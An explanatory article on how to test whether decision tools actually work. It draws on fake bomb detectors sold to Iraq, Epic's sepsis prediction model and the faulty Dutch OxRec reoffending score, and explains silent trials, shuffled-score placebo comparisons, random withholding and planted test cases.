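A bomb that passed a checkpoint should have been strong evidence against the device, but it was hard to interpret, partly because checkpoints also used other detection devices. The South China Morning Post's *Jail for Briton who sold fake bomb detectors to Iraq* reported that the court heard statements from British Army officers about bombings that killed civilians in Baghdad. Hone thought the fraud had very probably contributed to deaths and injuries, but accepted that nobody could prove it had caused any particular one.

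The purchases don't prove that the buyers believed in the device. *R v McCormick*, a post about the trial on the blog The View from LL2, cites an American inspector general's report that Iraq spent $122 million on the devices and that as much as $92 million went back to Iraqi officials in bribes. Those sums are hard to reconcile with the sales of just over $50 million that McCormick acknowledged in court. If even part of the bribery claim is true, some officials had a reason to buy the device whether or not it worked.

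Blind tests showed whether the devices worked, because users could not rely on what they already knew. The president of the company behind a similar device, the Sniffex, tested it at a public meeting, and it failed to find explosives when the user did not know where they were. In a US Navy test, the Sniffex did not react to two trucks that passed within 20 feet carrying half a ton of explosives. In other tests, the GT200 did no better than chance.

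Such a test can be short. Suppose a tester hides explosives in one of four boxes, and no one in the room, including the user, knows which. Over 20 rounds, a placebo will find the right box about five times, with only a 4% chance of finding it nine or more times. A detector that finds the right box 80% of the time will almost always get at least nine right.

Evidence against these devices did not quickly end their sale or use. The US military bought eight Sniffex devices for $50,000 despite the Navy's result. In January 2010, the British government banned exports of such detectors to Iraq and Afghanistan and warned other governments that the ADE 651 and GT200 were "wholly ineffective". More than three years later, Hone said people in some places were still using McCormick's devices.

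In April 2013, after a six-week trial, a jury found that McCormick had known the devices did not work and convicted him on three counts of fraud. Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. Bolton was convicted on two fraud charges in July and received seven years. In an earlier American case, police departments and school districts bought about 1,000 Quadro Trackers before the FBI declared the device a fake, but a court acquitted three of the company's leaders of mail fraud. A fraud conviction also requires proof of what the sellers knew or intended, so an acquittal does not show that the device worked.

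### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*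 noted that the hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. The table compares the alerts at that threshold with the average result of the same number of random alerts.

| | Epic's model | Random alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases caught | 843 (33%) | about 463 (18%) |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% | 7% |

The model was therefore weak but not a placebo. By the test used earlier for a single user, a doctor who followed up her own alerts would need about 160 of them to tell the model from random alerts. The alerts also added little to what doctors already did. The model caught a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 cases, 7% of the total.

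Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan explains that Epic had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score, and the resulting alert would look like independent support for her suspicion.

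Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model only on scores from before treatment began. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they report that its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is about chance. In that test, the score was close to a placebo for the patients who most needed an early warning.

Results elsewhere varied. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, put the model's average AUC at 0.65. The highest published AUC Dutta and colleagues mention for the model is 0.83, from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes.

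### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses Sepsis-3, a published clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each health system retrain the model on its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and the new version was clearly better. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's was 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version, but most alerts were still false alarms.

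These figures leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using such early scores. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. But in about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Ranking very ill patients above people well enough to go home is fairly easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would be more useful, the AUC was 0.75.

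Hospitals can keep using a tool after a published study finds that it fails. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the tool's original version.

### A Dutch risk score with swapped formulas

Dutch probation officers use a score called OxRec to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. They use it about 44,000 times a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026), and its results go into reports for prosecutors and judges (the Dutch government's Algoritmeregister).

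In early 2026, the country's justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had contained three faults since the service introduced the score in 2018. The software used the formula for suspects on convicted people and vice versa, gave drug use too little weight, and left out serious mental illness without adjusting the rest of the formula. The inspectorate estimated from simulations that about 21% of people would have been placed in a different risk category without the faults, usually a higher one.

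DutchNews.nl took this to mean that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the simulations compared the faulty calculation with the intended one, not with who reoffended. Nobody knows how much the faults reduced predictive accuracy. The score probably still carried some information, since it put most people in the intended category. Even a correct calculation would have had problems, because the formula relied on old data from other settings and groups of people.

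The faults lasted for about seven years, and staff had little encouragement to look for them. An internal podcast had told probation officers that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. An officer who believed this would have doubted her own judgement when a score looked too low. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate said the faults went unnoticed because nobody checked the systems, according to Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*.

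Some officers may have overruled wrong scores case by case, as workers in Allegheny County seem to have done. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not examine how much the score had influenced the officers' advice or how courts had used it. The probation service has paused OxRec and plans to resume using it once it is fixed.

### Validation on local data

The Michigan researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's model by comparing stored scores with outcomes at their own hospital. This method requires no new patients or changes to anyone's work, but it does require access to both sets of records and agreement on what counts as the outcome. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores had an AUC of 0.85 under one definition of sepsis and 0.94 under another.

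Results from other hospitals are a poor substitute for local testing. Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

If staff already use the tool, its alerts can affect the records used to evaluate it. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a blood culture and start antibiotics. Both count towards the definition of sepsis, so the alert can appear correct because of the care it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

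### Silent trials and the shuffled score

In a silent trial, the tool scores real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees the results. Dutta and colleagues ran one from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 visits. The alerts could not influence clinicians' treatment decisions, and the trial tested the software on the incomplete and delayed data it would receive in use.

A silent trial also lets analysts compare a score with a placebo without giving anyone random advice. Suppose a hospital silently scores 1,000 patients, of whom 200 get a high score and 50 develop sepsis. Afterwards, an analyst shuffles the scores among the same patients, which leaves 200 high scores but breaks any link between scores and patients.

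| | Patients | Sepsis cases, real score | Sepsis cases, average of many shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |
| Low score | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 40 (5%) |

The analyst repeats the shuffle 1,000 times and counts the sepsis cases with high scores each time. About 95% of the counts will lie between 5 and 15. The real score's count of 30 is far outside that range, so the score is not a placebo. If it had caught only 14 cases, the analyst could not have told it from noise. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the real score would have caught 140 cases while the shuffled copies averaged 100 and rarely passed 120, so the analyst could have told the difference.

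The analyst can also test whether the score adds anything to a fact doctors already know. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 patients have a fever, including 38 of the 50 with sepsis, and all 200 high scores went to patients with a fever. The analyst shuffles the scores separately among patients with a fever and among those without one. On average, the shuffled copies will put about 30 sepsis cases in the high group, the same as the real score, so doctors learn nothing from the score that they could not learn from a thermometer.

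The main drawback of a silent trial is delay, because patients go without a possibly useful tool while it runs. The trial also can't show whether staff would respond well to the score, or whether they could tell it from the shuffled copy. Dutta and colleagues stress that good statistics in a silent trial do not guarantee a clinical benefit. In a bail court, a silent trial would not solve the selective-labels problem.

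### Withholding the score at random

An organisation that already uses a tool can hide the score in a random share of cases, as the court in Dane County and the child-protection agency in Colorado did. Comparing these cases with the rest shows whether the score changes people's decisions and whether it improves outcomes.

A before-and-after comparison is a weak substitute for randomly withholding alerts. Dutta and colleagues describe one in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. But the hospital may also have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment did not improve. Random withholding avoids this problem if researchers count all deaths in each group rather than only deaths among patients diagnosed with sepsis.

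The drawback is that some people go without a tool that might have helped them, and detecting a health benefit can require a very large number of patients. Suppose a hospital could identify every sepsis patient in both groups. To detect a fall in their death rate from 10% to 9%, it would need about 10,600 sepsis patients in each group by the statistical standard used earlier. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study recorded 7,401 in total.

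Randomly withholding a score can't show why it has no effect, but it does leave some records that the score hasn't influenced, which the organisation can use to keep checking the score's accuracy. Hiding a small share of scores could reveal a fault that began years after the original validation.

### Planting cases with known answers

A planted case is a test item whose answer the tester knows but the user does not. The blind tests of bomb detectors used them. Planted cases can also test staff, as in the experiments in which professionals received deliberately wrong advice.

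OxRec's formula was public, so someone could have calculated the score for an invented suspect by hand, entered the same suspect in the probation software, and compared the results. A few such cases covering suspects, convicted people and drug users would have taken little time and would probably have exposed the OxRec faults.

But that test shows only that the software follows the formula. An invented suspect has no future behaviour, so testing whether the score predicts behaviour correctly requires real cases with known outcomes. A tool may also pass every planted case and fail on cases the tester didn't think to include. If the test takes place during ordinary work, the organisation has to make sure that nobody acts on an invented patient or family.

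### The tools that nobody caught

In all three cases, the decisive evidence came from tests or records that went beyond users' impressions. Case reports cover only the tools that someone caught and wrote about, so these cases can't show that users never notice when a tool is weak or worthless.

Suppose 100 organisations buy placebo tools. In 50 of them, staff soon realise the tool is useless and quietly stop using it. Researchers or inspectors later test five of the other 50 and publish what they find. All five reports will describe users who were fooled until outsiders arrived, although staff in half the organisations had found out for themselves. The remaining 45 placebos will still be in use, unreported.

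The cases also come from places where testing was possible. Testers could check whether a box contained explosives, and Michigan had researchers with access to patient records. A worthless score for something hard to measure, such as whether a child is safe at home, is less likely to end up in a case report.

Inspecting every tool in an organisation gives a less selective picture than waiting for a scandal. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined all four risk-assessment algorithms that the Dutch probation service used and found software faults only in OxRec. The other three estimate the risk of reoffending among male sex offenders. Two of them had not been validated on a Dutch population, and the third had, but with data from 1995 to 2002.
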